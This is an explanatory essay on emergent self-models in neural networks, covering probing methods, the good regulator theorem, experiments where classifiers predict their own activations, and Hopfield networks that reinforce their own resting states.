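# Self-models in neural networks: how they arise without being trained for, and what they are good for

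## What a self-model is and how to tell that one has emerged

A self-model is a representation inside a system that carries information about that system and can be used to predict or control it. The most familiar human example is the body schema, the brain's model of where the limbs are and how they move. Artificial neural networks can have self-models too. Engineers sometimes build one in or train a network to produce one, but researchers have also reported self-models in networks trained for something else, such as catching a ball, walking or continuing a text.

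A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and outputs one number, called its activation. Activations change with every input, but weights change only during training. The network's designers choose a training target, which is what the network should output for a given input, such as the digit in a picture or the next word of a text. They also choose a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the target. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. Agents that act in a game or a simulated world usually learn from a reward instead, which the procedure increases. In both cases, the designers set a goal for the network's output but don't specify the activations in the middle, which can take whatever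 values help reach that goal.

The term "self-model" means little unless one says what the model is about. A robot's controller might represent the robot's body, for example the length of its legs. An agent that can take in only part of a scene might represent its attention, meaning which part it is taking in. A network might also represent its own activations, the output it is about to produce, or its behavioural tendencies, such as how often a chatbot gives in when a user pushes back. Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, suggests that the brain may need a model of attention to control it, just as it needs a model of the arm to control the arm. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) adds another possibility, a model of what would happen to a network's workings if someone altered one of its parts. A network can have a good model of one of these things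 and no model of the others, so evidence that it models its body doesn't show that it models its activations.

### Four degrees of design

Reports of self-models also differ in how much of the self-model the designers supplied.

- The designers wire it in. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The Attention Schema Theory in a Neural Network Agent*, gave a ball-tracking agent a built-in display of where its own attention was. Agents that lacked the display from the start were worse at learning the task.
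- The designers train for it. They add a second training target, with its own term in the loss, that asks for information about the network. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, did this when they trained image and text classifiers to predict their own activations.
- The designers supply a spare resource, and only the main task shapes how the agent uses it. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024), by Piefke, Doerig and colleagues, the resource was a movable square that came to carry information about the agent's attention.
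- The designers supply neither a resource nor a target. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, trained ordinary robot controllers on several behaviours in turn and then looked for a group of units that stayed the same throughout.

A self-model is emergent if it arises without a training target for it and without anyone wiring it in, so only the spare-resource cases and the cases with neither resource nor target can qualify. "Emergent" is also commonly used to mean appearing suddenly, but this definition doesn't require that.

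The boundaries are less sharp than the list suggests. A spare resource can be a strong hint. Piefke and colleagues supplied a marker of the same size as the attention window, which is more suggestive than a blank memory. In language models, it would be odd to call a self-description emergent if the developer trained for it, for example by training a chatbot to answer that it is an AI system made by a certain company. The interesting candidates for emergent self-knowledge are facts about the model that never appeared as answers in its training examples.

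### Three tests

To show that a network has an emergent self-model, researchers have to show that the network contains the relevant information, that the information is about that particular network, and that the network uses it. Many published claims come with evidence for only one or two of these.

The usual tool for finding information in a network is a probe, a small separate model that predicts a chosen quantity from the network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. The researcher runs many inputs through a trained network, keeping its weights fixed, and records the activations at some layer. The researcher then labels each recording with the true value of the quantity, such as the current position of the agent's attention, trains the probe on some of the labeled recordings, and measures its accuracy on the rest.

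A probe's accuracy means little by itself. Probes can decode a good deal even from a network with random weights, so Belinkov recommends comparing results with baselines of that sort. A powerful probe may also memorise its training examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 that the probe also be given a control task with random labels, which it can learn only by memorising. They subtracted its accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity. Simple linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the activations, tend to have high selectivity, while more complex probes tend to have low selectivity.

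Self-models pose an extra difficulty because a network's activations contain some information about the network for trivial reasons. The network computes its later activations and its output from its earlier activations, so the earlier ones must contain information about both. A probe that predicts the output from the layer just before it therefore shows only that the network computes its output from that layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes two conditions that help, written for models of the outside world but easily transferred to self-models. A model is "learned" if no equally simple function could read the same information straight from the input, and "emergent" if no equally simple function could read it from the output. An agent whose camera shows its own arm fails the "learned" condition if a linear probe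 can find the arm's position in the raw picture.

We also need to know whether the information is about this system in particular. If part of a walking robot's controller stays the same whatever the robot is doing, it may encode the robot's legs, or it may encode gravity, which is the same for every robot. A language model that correctly predicts it will refuse some request might have information about itself, or it might be relying on the general fact that chatbots refuse such requests. To test this directly, we can change the system, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the representation changes too.

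Where that isn't practical, researchers build a comparison case. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, worked with a small network whose actions altered the signal it was trying to predict. For the control, Ye replaced these actions with noise that had the same mean, variance and autocorrelation (how strongly each value resembles the one before) but didn't come from the network. For language models, the usual comparison is cross-prediction, in which a second model makes the same forecast about the first. If the first model forecasts itself better than a second model with the same behavioural data can, it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that the other model lacks. This standard is demanding, because a real self-model might contain only what a careful observer could also work out.

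Probes cannot settle the remaining test, use, because they can detect information that the network does not rely on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) generated pairs of strings from the letters a and b, up to thirty letters long, and trained a network to decide only whether both strings began with the same letter. Before training, they picked half of the strings at random and inserted a letter c somewhere after the first letter. The c was noise, so relying on it could only make the network's answers worse. Yet a probe could tell from the network's activations, well above chance, whether a string contained a c. With fewer units, the network did its task just as well but the probe did worse, which suggests that information about the c had remained in the activations simply because there was room for it.

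The same thing happens with real language. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one English sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences about 80 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and they did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word representations learned earlier from other text. When the networks learned these from scratch, the figure fell to between 61 and 63 per cent, still above chance.

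A network can also use information that a probe can barely read from its activations, so a weak probe result is poor evidence that the network lacks a self-model. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions affected the network's answer, though a probe could barely read the count from them. The reverse was true in the final layer, where a probe could read the count accurately from activations at the same positions, but those activations had no effect on the answer.

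To find out whether a network uses a representation, one has to change the representation and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues' model case is a 2017 study by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. When they fixed the unit at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. Elazar and colleagues use another method, in which they find the direction in the activations that a probe reads, remove it, and measure how much the network's performance changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still cites this method as the answer to the problem that a network may not use a feature that a probe can read.

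Interference experiments also need controls. Damaging almost any part of a network can make it perform worse, so Jhunjhunwala and colleagues compared damage to their candidate "self" with damage to other parts of the same controller. An agent may also fail without some input only because it has never had to work without it, so Piefke and colleagues scrambled their agent's spare resource as well as removing it. It is also easy to interfere with the wrong thing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false in a language model and broke its direction down into finer features. The features that best matched the probe's direction were often not the ones driving the model's answers. Choosing features by how active they were, as well as how closely they matched, changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often.

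### The good regulator theorem

The classic argument for expecting a network to develop a self-model comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that control requires modelling. They add that no one need have built the model explicitly, since it may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved."

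The set-up has three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. For a thermostat, S might be the weather outside, R the heating or cooling, and Z the temperature of the room. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes spread out. The theorem is that the simplest regulator that keeps this entropy as low as possible always responds to a given state of the system with the same action, so its action is a function of the state, R = h(S).

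For the proof, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes picks one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. One of those outcomes is at least as likely overall as the other. If the regulator always picked the action leading to that one, the outcomes would be less spread out and the entropy would fall, so the regulator wasn't optimal. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of them gets its usual outcome five times in six and a different one otherwise, for an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Always picking the action that leads to the usual outcome brings the entropy to zero. An optimal regulator could still choose randomly between actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby rule that out as needless complexity.

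This result is much weaker than the paper's title implies. The function h can be almost anything. It can copy the state unchanged, or, if one action works in every state, it can be a constant, in which case the regulator's action carries no information about the system. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. Wentworth (2021) explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that an optimal regulator behaves like one that first works out the state of the system and then acts on it, but it need not do this internally. Conant and Ashby concede that needlessly complex regulators can be equally good without being models. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) repeats an older complaint that their definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose. Li and colleagues doubt that the theorem's premises hold in real-world settings, including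 neural networks.

The theorem also doesn't establish that a regulator models itself. It concerns a model of the thing regulated, and Conant and Ashby concluded from it that the brain must model its environment. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a broader result with a different notion of model. Whenever an agent succeeds at regulation, an observer can treat its internal states as beliefs that update consistently with what it senses. Those beliefs are about the environment even when the agent is regulating itself, as an animal does with its body temperature. They may also be trivial, since even a doorstop can be treated as having a single, unchanging belief that all is well.

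Conant and Ashby's argument gives a reason to expect a self-model only if the regulator and the system it regulates are both inside the agent. If the regulator is the part that steers attention, the system it regulates is attention, and the argument suggests that the agent will have a model of its attention. Attention schema theory, which proposes that the brain uses such a model to control its attention, is partly inspired by Conant and Ashby in this way. Applying the argument inside an agent is legitimate, since Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer chooses where to draw the agent's boundary, but this version has every weakness of the original theorem.

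Wentworth does find conditions under which an optimal regulator must contain a model in a substantial sense. Information has to arrive in at least two stages, so that the regulator must store something from the earlier stage. It has to store no more than it needs. And the later information has to be able to determine which of many tasks the regulator faces, so that anything about the system's state might turn out to matter. The regulator must then store the equivalent of a full probability distribution over the system's possible states, given the earlier information. If the system is part of the agent itself, this suggests looking for self-models where an agent has to remember something about itself that it can't read off its current input, and needs that information for more than one purpose. This is only a suggestion, because trained networks are rarely optimal and often have storage to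 spare, as the stray letter c showed.

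## Training a network to predict its own activations

Premakumar and colleagues trained classifiers, networks that sort images or texts into categories, to predict their own activations. They wanted to find out what else about the networks would change, and expected the activations to become easier to predict and the networks to become simpler overall. The training targets included self-modeling but not this simplification.

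### The experiment

A classifier's last layer normally gives one score per category. Premakumar and colleagues widened it so that it also output a guess at the activations of an earlier layer. A digit classifier with 512 units in its hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) then has 522 outputs, of which ten are scores for the digits and the rest are guesses about its own hidden units. Training minimised the loss

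L = w_c L_c + (w_s/n)(â − a)²

L_c is the usual classification loss, which is high when the network gives the right category a low probability. The second term is for the auxiliary task, where (â − a)² is the sum of squared differences between the network's predictions, â, and the n target activations, a. The weights w_c and w_s set how much each task counts. The experiments varied w_s, the "auxiliary weight", and compared the results with a baseline that had no self-prediction outputs.

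| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Name a handwritten digit | Name the object in a small colour photo | Tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones |
| Network | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | ResNet18, a standard image network, plus a hidden layer of 2,000 units | Word embeddings feeding a hidden layer of 128 units |
| Target activations | The hidden layer | The added hidden layer and its input | The hidden layer |
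| Auxiliary weights | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 100, 500 |
| Test examples | 10,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |

The results for each version are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds. The auxiliary weights can't be compared across the three tasks, because the squared error depends on the size of the activations. If a layer's activations are a tenth of the size, its loss is a hundredth as large, and it needs a hundred times the auxiliary weight to have the same influence.

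Before measuring anything, Premakumar and colleagues deleted the self-prediction outputs, so that each network had the same structure as its baseline and any difference had to lie in the weights. The self-predictions fed into nothing else, so deleting them did not change the classification. The networks held information about themselves but never used it, and any benefit came from the training rather than the self-model. This limits what the experiment can show about the usefulness of self-models. It is also unclear how good the self-models were, because the published results cover how well the networks classified but not how well they predicted their own activations.

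### Two measures of complexity

The first measure is the standard deviation of the weights in the final layer. An input whose weight is close to zero has almost no effect on the unit, so a narrow distribution around zero suggests that the network relies on fewer of its connections.

The spread of the weights is a crude measure, because it can change when the network's behaviour doesn't. Many networks use units that output zero for a negative sum and pass a positive one on unchanged. If we halve the weights coming into such a unit and double the weights going out, the network computes the same function, but its final layer has larger weights.

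The second measure, the real log canonical threshold or RLCT, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain it in terms of volume. Take a trained network and consider all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within some small tolerance ε of the minimum. Call the volume of this region V(ε). As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, and leaving aside a logarithmic factor it does so as

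V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the RLCT. If it is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings do almost as well as the trained one and the weights don't have to be precise. Each time we halve the tolerance, we need about λ more bits to specify the weights.

For a network with two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², both weights matter equally and the RLCT, λ, is 1. If the loss is instead w₁²w₂⁴, setting either weight to zero makes the loss zero, whatever the other weight is, and λ is only 1/4. In a classical statistical model, where each of d parameters has its own effect, λ is d/2. People therefore describe the RLCT as a count of effective parameters, though strictly it is half the count. Halving the weights on one side of a unit and doubling them on the other can change the spread of the weights, but it doesn't change the true RLCT.

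Nobody can calculate the RLCT exactly for most networks, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by wandering around near the trained weights. Each step combines a push downhill on the loss, some random noise, and a pull back towards the starting point. With N training examples, trained weights w*, and visited weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the estimate is

λ̂ = (N / log N) × (average of L(w_t) − L(w*))

The estimate is low if the loss barely rises in the neighbourhood. The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, where the correct value is known from theory. No correct value is known for a network like ResNet18, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing networks only if they differ in a single respect.

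### Results

On MNIST, the final-layer weights were less widely spread in the self-modelling networks than in the baseline networks, and in most cases the spread narrowed further as the auxiliary weight rose. Excluding some failed runs in the smaller networks, the RLCT was also lower in the self-modelling networks at all four layer sizes, and it always fell further as the auxiliary weight rose.

On both CIFAR-10 and IMDB, the RLCT fell as the auxiliary weight rose, and the networks' weights ended up less widely spread than in the baseline. But on CIFAR-10, a larger auxiliary weight didn't consistently narrow the spread further. In a later summary, Premakumar and colleagues call the overall trend a dose-response relationship.

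The networks' classification accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly on the two image tasks and rose slightly on IMDB, mainly at the auxiliary weight of 500. The MNIST networks with 64 and 128 hidden units failed to learn the digits properly at auxiliary weights of 20 and 50, and their RLCT estimates were anomalous because training had found no minimum to measure around. Premakumar and colleagues speculate that the main benefit may be social, since a more regular agent should be easier for others to predict. Consistent with this, *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) found that agents with an attention schema are easier for others to interpret.

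The RLCT figures are the main evidence for the argument, and there are reasons to be careful with them. Premakumar and colleagues chose the sampler's settings by eye, looking for runs in which the loss climbed smoothly to a plateau. Their acceptance rate, a standard check on how much numerical error the sampler's steps introduce, was fairly low. It should be close to 1, and Lau and colleagues advise adjusting the step size until it is between 0.9 and 0.95. Premakumar and colleagues think the likely cause is that they never reduced the step size during sampling, but they don't know whether doing so would have improved the estimates.

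The pull back towards the trained weights may also have been too strong. Its strength was 1,000 for the image networks (the supplement also gives 100 for the ResNet) and 10 for IMDB. Lau and colleagues warn that too strong a pull can outweigh the loss. The sampler then hardly leaves its starting point, and the estimate mostly reflects how steep the loss is there. That steepness does change when the weights on one side of a unit shrink and those on the other side grow, so the estimate loses the RLCT's main advantage over simpler measures.

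I think a more serious problem is where the sampling starts.

The method assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss. The RLCT here is estimated for the classification loss, but a self-modelling network is trained to a minimum of the combined loss. The classification loss can still fall from that point unless self-prediction no longer contributes a gradient to the weights that both tasks share. If the sampler moves to weights with a lower classification loss, its estimate will be too low, and Lau and colleagues report that it can even be negative. This bias would tend to grow with the auxiliary weight, so it could produce a downward trend like the one in the results. One way to check would be to delete the extra outputs and train every network a little longer on classification alone.

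Even an accurate RLCT wouldn't show that self-modelling does anything that other training methods don't. Lau and colleagues found that a higher learning rate, smaller batches of training examples, more momentum, or an ordinary penalty on large weights also lowers the RLCT of ResNet18. These are all forms of regularisation, meaning anything in training that favours simpler solutions. The RLCT results suggest that self-prediction is another form of regularisation, but they don't show how it works.

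### Why the network changes

Training a network to predict its own activations can reduce the error either by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict, because both depend on the network's weights. In most prediction tasks the target is fixed, so the only way to reduce the error is to predict better.

We can see both effects in the simplest version of the set-up. Let h be the list of n hidden activations, which are both what the last layer reads and what it has to guess. Let W be the weights that produce the guesses, and ignore any constant terms. The guesses are then Wh, the target is h, and the self-prediction loss for one input is

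L_s = (1/n)||Wh − h||² = (1/n)||(W − I)h||²

where I is the identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged. The slopes of this loss are

∂L_s/∂W = (2/n)(W − I)hhᵀ

∂L_s/∂h = (2/n)(W − I)ᵀ(W − I)h

Training uses the gradient with respect to W to make W better at copying the activations that occur. The gradient with respect to h passes back to the earlier weights, which produce h. Training changes these weights so that the remaining difference between W and the identity matrix I adds less to the loss, for example by making the activations smaller.

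Suppose a network has one hidden unit with activation h = 2 and predicts that activation as wh, with w = 0.4. The prediction is 0.8, so the loss is (0.8 − 2)² = 1.44. The slope of the loss is 2(w − 1)h² = −4.8 in w and 2(w − 1)²h = 1.44 in h, so training raises w and lowers h.

The slope in h is the sum of two parts. Increasing h changes the guess, which contributes 2(wh − h)w = −0.96, and it changes the target, which contributes −2(wh − h) = 2.4. The first part alone would make the activation grow, so in this example the activation shrinks only because changing h also changes the target.

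The activation doesn't have to shrink much. If training takes very small steps and nothing else affects h, the quantity h² − (1 − w)² stays constant. It starts at 3.64 in the example, so w ends at 1 and h at about 1.91, slightly below its starting value. If h starts at 0.3 instead, it falls to zero and w stops at about 0.48. Self-prediction thus removes a weak activation but barely shrinks a strong one. If the same thing happens to whole patterns of activity in a larger layer, the layer would become simpler by losing some patterns as well as by shrinking the rest. The published results don't include the activations, so we can't use them to check whether this happened.

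### Copying

When the team announced the result, readers raised several objections. An obvious one is that the task has a trivial solution. The last layer receives the hidden activations as input, so the network can predict them perfectly by copying them (W = I), which would hardly count as learning about itself.

The team replied that W moved towards the identity during training but never reached it, and that the benefits persisted when the target was an earlier layer. A reader then asked why W never reached the identity, given that the predictions have their own weights and perfect copying wouldn't interfere with classification. The team answered that training finds local optima and that the two tasks interact in complicated ways through the activations they share.

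This answer isn't very convincing, because for any fixed set of activations, L_s has no inferior local minima as a function of W. A simpler explanation is that W only has to copy the activations that actually occur. Suppose that two hidden units always have the same activation. A 2×2 matrix with 1/2 in every entry then predicts both of them perfectly, though it is far from the identity. W can therefore differ from I and still copy perfectly, so we would need to see the self-prediction error to know whether it does.

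The earlier-layer result is better evidence, because the last layer can't copy activations it doesn't receive. The same is true of part of the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the target included the input to the added hidden layer. The last layer had to reconstruct that input from the hidden layer's output, and the fall in the RLCT was particularly clear there.

Copying would also limit how self-prediction can affect the rest of the network. Once W copies perfectly, the loss and both slopes are zero, so the auxiliary task no longer has any influence. Any lasting simplification must then come from early training or from incomplete copying.

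### Shrinking the activations

Another reader suggested that the network might always predict zero while training made the target activations small. Self-prediction would then be an indirect form of activation regularisation, which penalises large activations. In the extreme case where W = 0, the self-prediction loss is (1/n)||h||², which is exactly such a penalty.

The team accepted that training a network to predict its own activations resembles activation regularisation, but argued that the two aren't equivalent. The penalty's strength depends on how far W is from the identity, and W changes in response to the activations. The gradient with respect to W also depends on how the activations vary together, through the term hhᵀ. The team agreed that a direct comparison with activation regularisation, using the same complexity measures, would be worth doing.

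The final-layer weights offer some evidence that the networks did more than shrink their activations. If every hidden activation halved, the last layer would have to double its classification weights to produce the same scores, but in the experiments those weights got smaller on all three tasks.

But the network doesn't have to produce the same scores, because accuracy depends only on which category scores highest. A network with smaller activations and smaller weights could be just as accurate but less confident. Small activations also slow the growth of the weights that multiply them, because the gradient of the classification loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies. After a fixed amount of training, those weights might not have grown as much. This could explain the MNIST and IMDB results, where training used ordinary gradient descent. It explains the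 CIFAR-10 results less well, because the team used Adam, which largely cancels out differences in gradient size. Figures for the classification loss would help show whether the network is less confident, since they reflect confidence as well as accuracy.

### Spare capacity

A third objection is that even the smallest MNIST networks were highly accurate, which suggests that they had more units than they needed. The auxiliary task may simply have used up the spare units, leaving less room to memorise training examples. If so, the harder the main task, the less self-prediction a network of a given size can do before its performance suffers. This fits well with the breakdown of the two smallest networks at high auxiliary weights, and with the slight gain on IMDB if the baseline there was overfitting.

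However, copying takes up little of the hidden layer's capacity, since the activations are already there and the predictions have their own weights. The objection therefore holds only if the networks were doing something more demanding than copying. The breakdown could also have occurred because multiplying a loss by 50 multiplies its gradients by 50, and a learning rate that suits classification may then be too large for training to settle. Repeating the runs with a smaller learning rate would distinguish between the two explanations.

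### Collapse in self-predictive learning

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. In self-predictive learning, a network turns each situation into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a predictor uses the current representation to forecast the next one. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* that the forecasts can be perfect if the network gives every situation the same representation, but that representation then contains no information. This failure is called representation collapse.

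The standard remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats the target as a constant when calculating gradients. Training can then improve the prediction but can't make the target easier to predict. Tang and colleagues analysed an idealised linear case in which the predictor is always optimal for the current representation. They proved that with a stop-gradient, the vectors that make up the representation keep their lengths and the angles between them, so vectors that start out different can't become the same.

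They also tested this in 100 randomly generated environments, using representations with two parts that started at right angles. The parts stayed nearly at right angles under the conditions of the proof, but began to line up when they let the gradient flow into the target or added noise to the predictor. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) gives a related proof for linear models and reports that the parts stayed several orders of magnitude less similar with a stop-gradient than without one.

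Premakumar and colleagues used no stop-gradient, so training changed both the predictions and the activations being predicted. The gradient through the target causes both the simplification they were looking for and the collapse that others try to prevent. Their networks didn't collapse because classification requires hidden activations that differ from one digit to another, and because the networks could reduce the prediction error harmlessly by copying their activations. Reinforcement learning agents usually can't copy their target because it lies in the future.

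A high auxiliary weight weakens the first of these safeguards. The small MNIST networks that stopped recognising digits may have partly collapsed, though we'd need to examine their hidden activations to be sure. A network that gives the same answer to every input is also very simple, so a drop in complexity isn't good in itself.

### Later experiments

Two later projects come close to including the missing controls. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network alongside the main one to reconstruct the main network's activations. The second network was an autoencoder, which compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. As in the earlier experiment, the main network's loss included the reconstruction error. But the team first rescaled the activations to a fixed mean and variance, so the main network couldn't reduce the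 error by shrinking them. They also gave the middle layer only two units, so the autoencoder couldn't copy the activations.

They tested the method on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. Small networks often memorise the training problems in this task quickly and only much later begin to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the main network typically took 98,000 training steps to reach 99 per cent accuracy on new problems. The version most like self-prediction reconstructs a whole layer's activations for one problem at a time. The results for this version, with eight runs of each kind, were:

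- 31,000 steps when the autoencoder learned only from the activations that it already reconstructed best;
- 41,000 steps when the autoencoder kept its random starting weights and learned nothing;
- 59,000 steps when the autoencoder learned from all the activations.

All three autoencoders beat weight decay alone, so pressure towards regular activations can help even when shrinking and copying are impossible. A random autoencoder, which had no information about the network, helped more than one trained on all the network's activations, so at least some of the benefit doesn't require an accurate model of the network. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder trained on everything adapts to the network's irregular activations and so stops discouraging them. The comparison slightly favours the selective autoencoder, because the other two used settings chosen for it. When the team applied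 the method to individual attention connections, only one of eight runs with a random autoencoder succeeded in time, while the selective version needed 8,000 steps.

The other project, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025), used a stop-gradient. It trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict their own next hidden state from the current one and the next word or symbol. On a dataset of taxi routes through Manhattan, the self-predicting transformer's hidden states spread over about 53 effective dimensions, compared with about 160 for an ordinary transformer. Both always chose legal turns on familiar kinds of routes. When the researchers forced random detours, the self-predicting transformer completed 95 per cent of its routes validly, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary one.

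Training a network to predict its own states can therefore make those states more compact even when a stop-gradient keeps the gradient from flowing into the target. Teoh and colleagues got better performance with the stop-gradient than without it. Another transformer in the same comparison, trained to predict several symbols ahead rather than its own states, did almost as well, with about 58 effective dimensions and the same 95 per cent on detours. Much of the gain on this task may therefore come from predicting further ahead. The benefits were small in larger language models, with 1.3 billion parameters. Self-prediction raised their average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 58.8 to at most 59.2 per cent, and made them slightly worse at predicting the next word.

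### What would settle it

Neither project repeats the original experiment, and there seems to be no published replication of it. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* cites the result as a precedent for making self-prediction part of what a network learns, but tests something else. Anyone attempting a replication would need to sort out some details first, since Premakumar and colleagues give the length of CIFAR-10 training as 150 epochs (passes through the training data) in one place and 250 in another. A few additional conditions would make it much more informative:

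- Block the gradient through the target. If the networks still become simpler, the cause isn't that training makes the target easier to predict. In the one-unit example, this change would make the activation grow instead of shrink.
- Penalise the size of the activations directly, just enough to shrink them as much as self-prediction does. If the weights and the RLCT change in the same way, self-prediction adds nothing beyond the penalty.
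- Have the network predict the activations of a separate, frozen network that was trained on the same task from a different random start. This is also extra work, but the target can't become simpler. If the effect is just as large, it has nothing to do with the network predicting itself.
- Rescale the target activations to a fixed variance, as Sheppard's team did, to rule out shrinking as the explanation.

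## Networks that memorise their own resting states and find better solutions

The self-predictions in Premakumar and colleagues' networks did not affect the networks' answers. A Hopfield network, which is an older and simpler kind, can store information about its own behaviour in the same weights that produce that behaviour. When Watson, Buckley and Mills tried this in 2009, the network got better at solving the problem encoded in its original weights and found solutions it had never reached before.

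### How a Hopfield network settles

A Hopfield network has N units, each in one of two states, +1 or −1. Every pair of units i and j has a weight w_ij, which is the same in both directions. A positive weight favours agreement and a negative weight favours disagreement. The network updates one randomly chosen unit at a time. It multiplies the state of each other unit by the weight connecting it to the chosen unit, adds up the results, and sets the chosen unit to +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

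John Hopfield introduced the model in 1982, unknowingly building on work by Amari from ten years earlier, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) recounts. He borrowed the idea of an energy from physics:

E = −½ sᵀWs = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j

Here s is the list of states and W the table of weights. The ½ is there because the sum counts every pair twice. A pair of units lowers the energy if their states fit their weight and raises it otherwise. When a unit's state conflicts with its input h, flipping the unit lowers the energy by 2|h|. The energy therefore never rises, and since the network has only finitely many states, it must eventually come to rest. Researchers call a resting state an attractor. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it.

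Hopfield networks have two standard uses. One is memory, where the designer chooses weights that make certain patterns into resting states, so that the network can restore a damaged copy of a pattern. The usual way to store a pattern is Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which raises the weight between units that agree and lowers it between units that disagree:

w_ij ← w_ij + δ s_i s_j

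The learning rate δ sets the size of the change.

Hopfield networks are also used for optimisation. The weights encode the constraints of a problem, for example that neighbouring countries on a map need different colours, and low-energy states satisfy many of these constraints. But the network stops at the first state that flipping any single unit cannot improve, and this is often a poor solution. Hopfield and Tank's network for planning a tour of ten cities found one of the two shortest tours in only about half of its trials, according to *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese, 2025).

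### The algorithm

In *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks*, Watson, Buckley and Mills combined the two uses. They started with weights that encode a problem and repeated three steps:

1. Set every unit to a random state.
2. Let the network relax until it comes to rest.
3. Make a small Hebbian change to the weights, towards the state it has reached.

The network keeps the changed weights when it restarts. The team judged each resting state by its energy under a saved copy of the original weights, because the Hebbian changes lower a state's energy without making it a better solution.

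A network can find better solutions by repeatedly storing the resting states it reaches, even when many of them are mediocre. Each Hebbian change makes the stored state more stable and tends to enlarge its basin, so the network returns there more often and stores it again. Basins can grow only at each other's expense, and the better states start with an advantage because low-energy states tend to have large basins. Without random restarts, the network would only reinforce the first resting state it reached.

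This explains how a network might come to settle more often into the best of the states it has visited, but not how it finds better ones.

### A small example

Take 15 units in five groups of three, with a weight of 1 between units in the same group and 0.15 between units in different groups. If every group is unanimous, a unit receives an input of size 2 from its own group and at most 12 × 0.15 = 1.8 from the others, so it never flips. Any combination of unanimous groups is therefore a resting state. Flipping every unit changes neither the energy nor what the network learns, so we can count a state and its mirror image as one, which leaves 16 states:

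| Groups in the minority | Number of states | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −28.5 |
| One | 5 | −17.7 |
| Two | 10 | −12.3 |

Suppose the restarts lead only to the five states with one group in the minority, each equally often, and δ is 0.001. Any two groups agree in three of these states and disagree in two, so visiting each state once adds a net 0.001 to each weight between them. The weights within groups stay at 1 because Watson and colleagues capped all weights at that size.

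After about 17 rounds, the weights between groups reach 0.167. For each unit in the minority group, the combined influence of the twelve units outside the group (12 × 0.167) is now slightly more than the 2 from its two partners inside it. The minority group flips, and the network settles into full agreement, the best state, which it had never visited. Each round lowers the energy of full agreement, as measured with the changing weights, by 0.09, but that of each visited state by only 0.018. This is because the network stores what the visited states have in common, and full agreement fits that better than any of them does.

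The network can learn how the groups should relate because restarts lead it to the better states more often. When a group starts out divided, a unit may receive opposite signals from its two partners, and the units in other groups then push it towards their own majority. If the network reached all 16 states equally often, the agreements and disagreements between groups would cancel exactly, and it would learn nothing about how the groups should relate.

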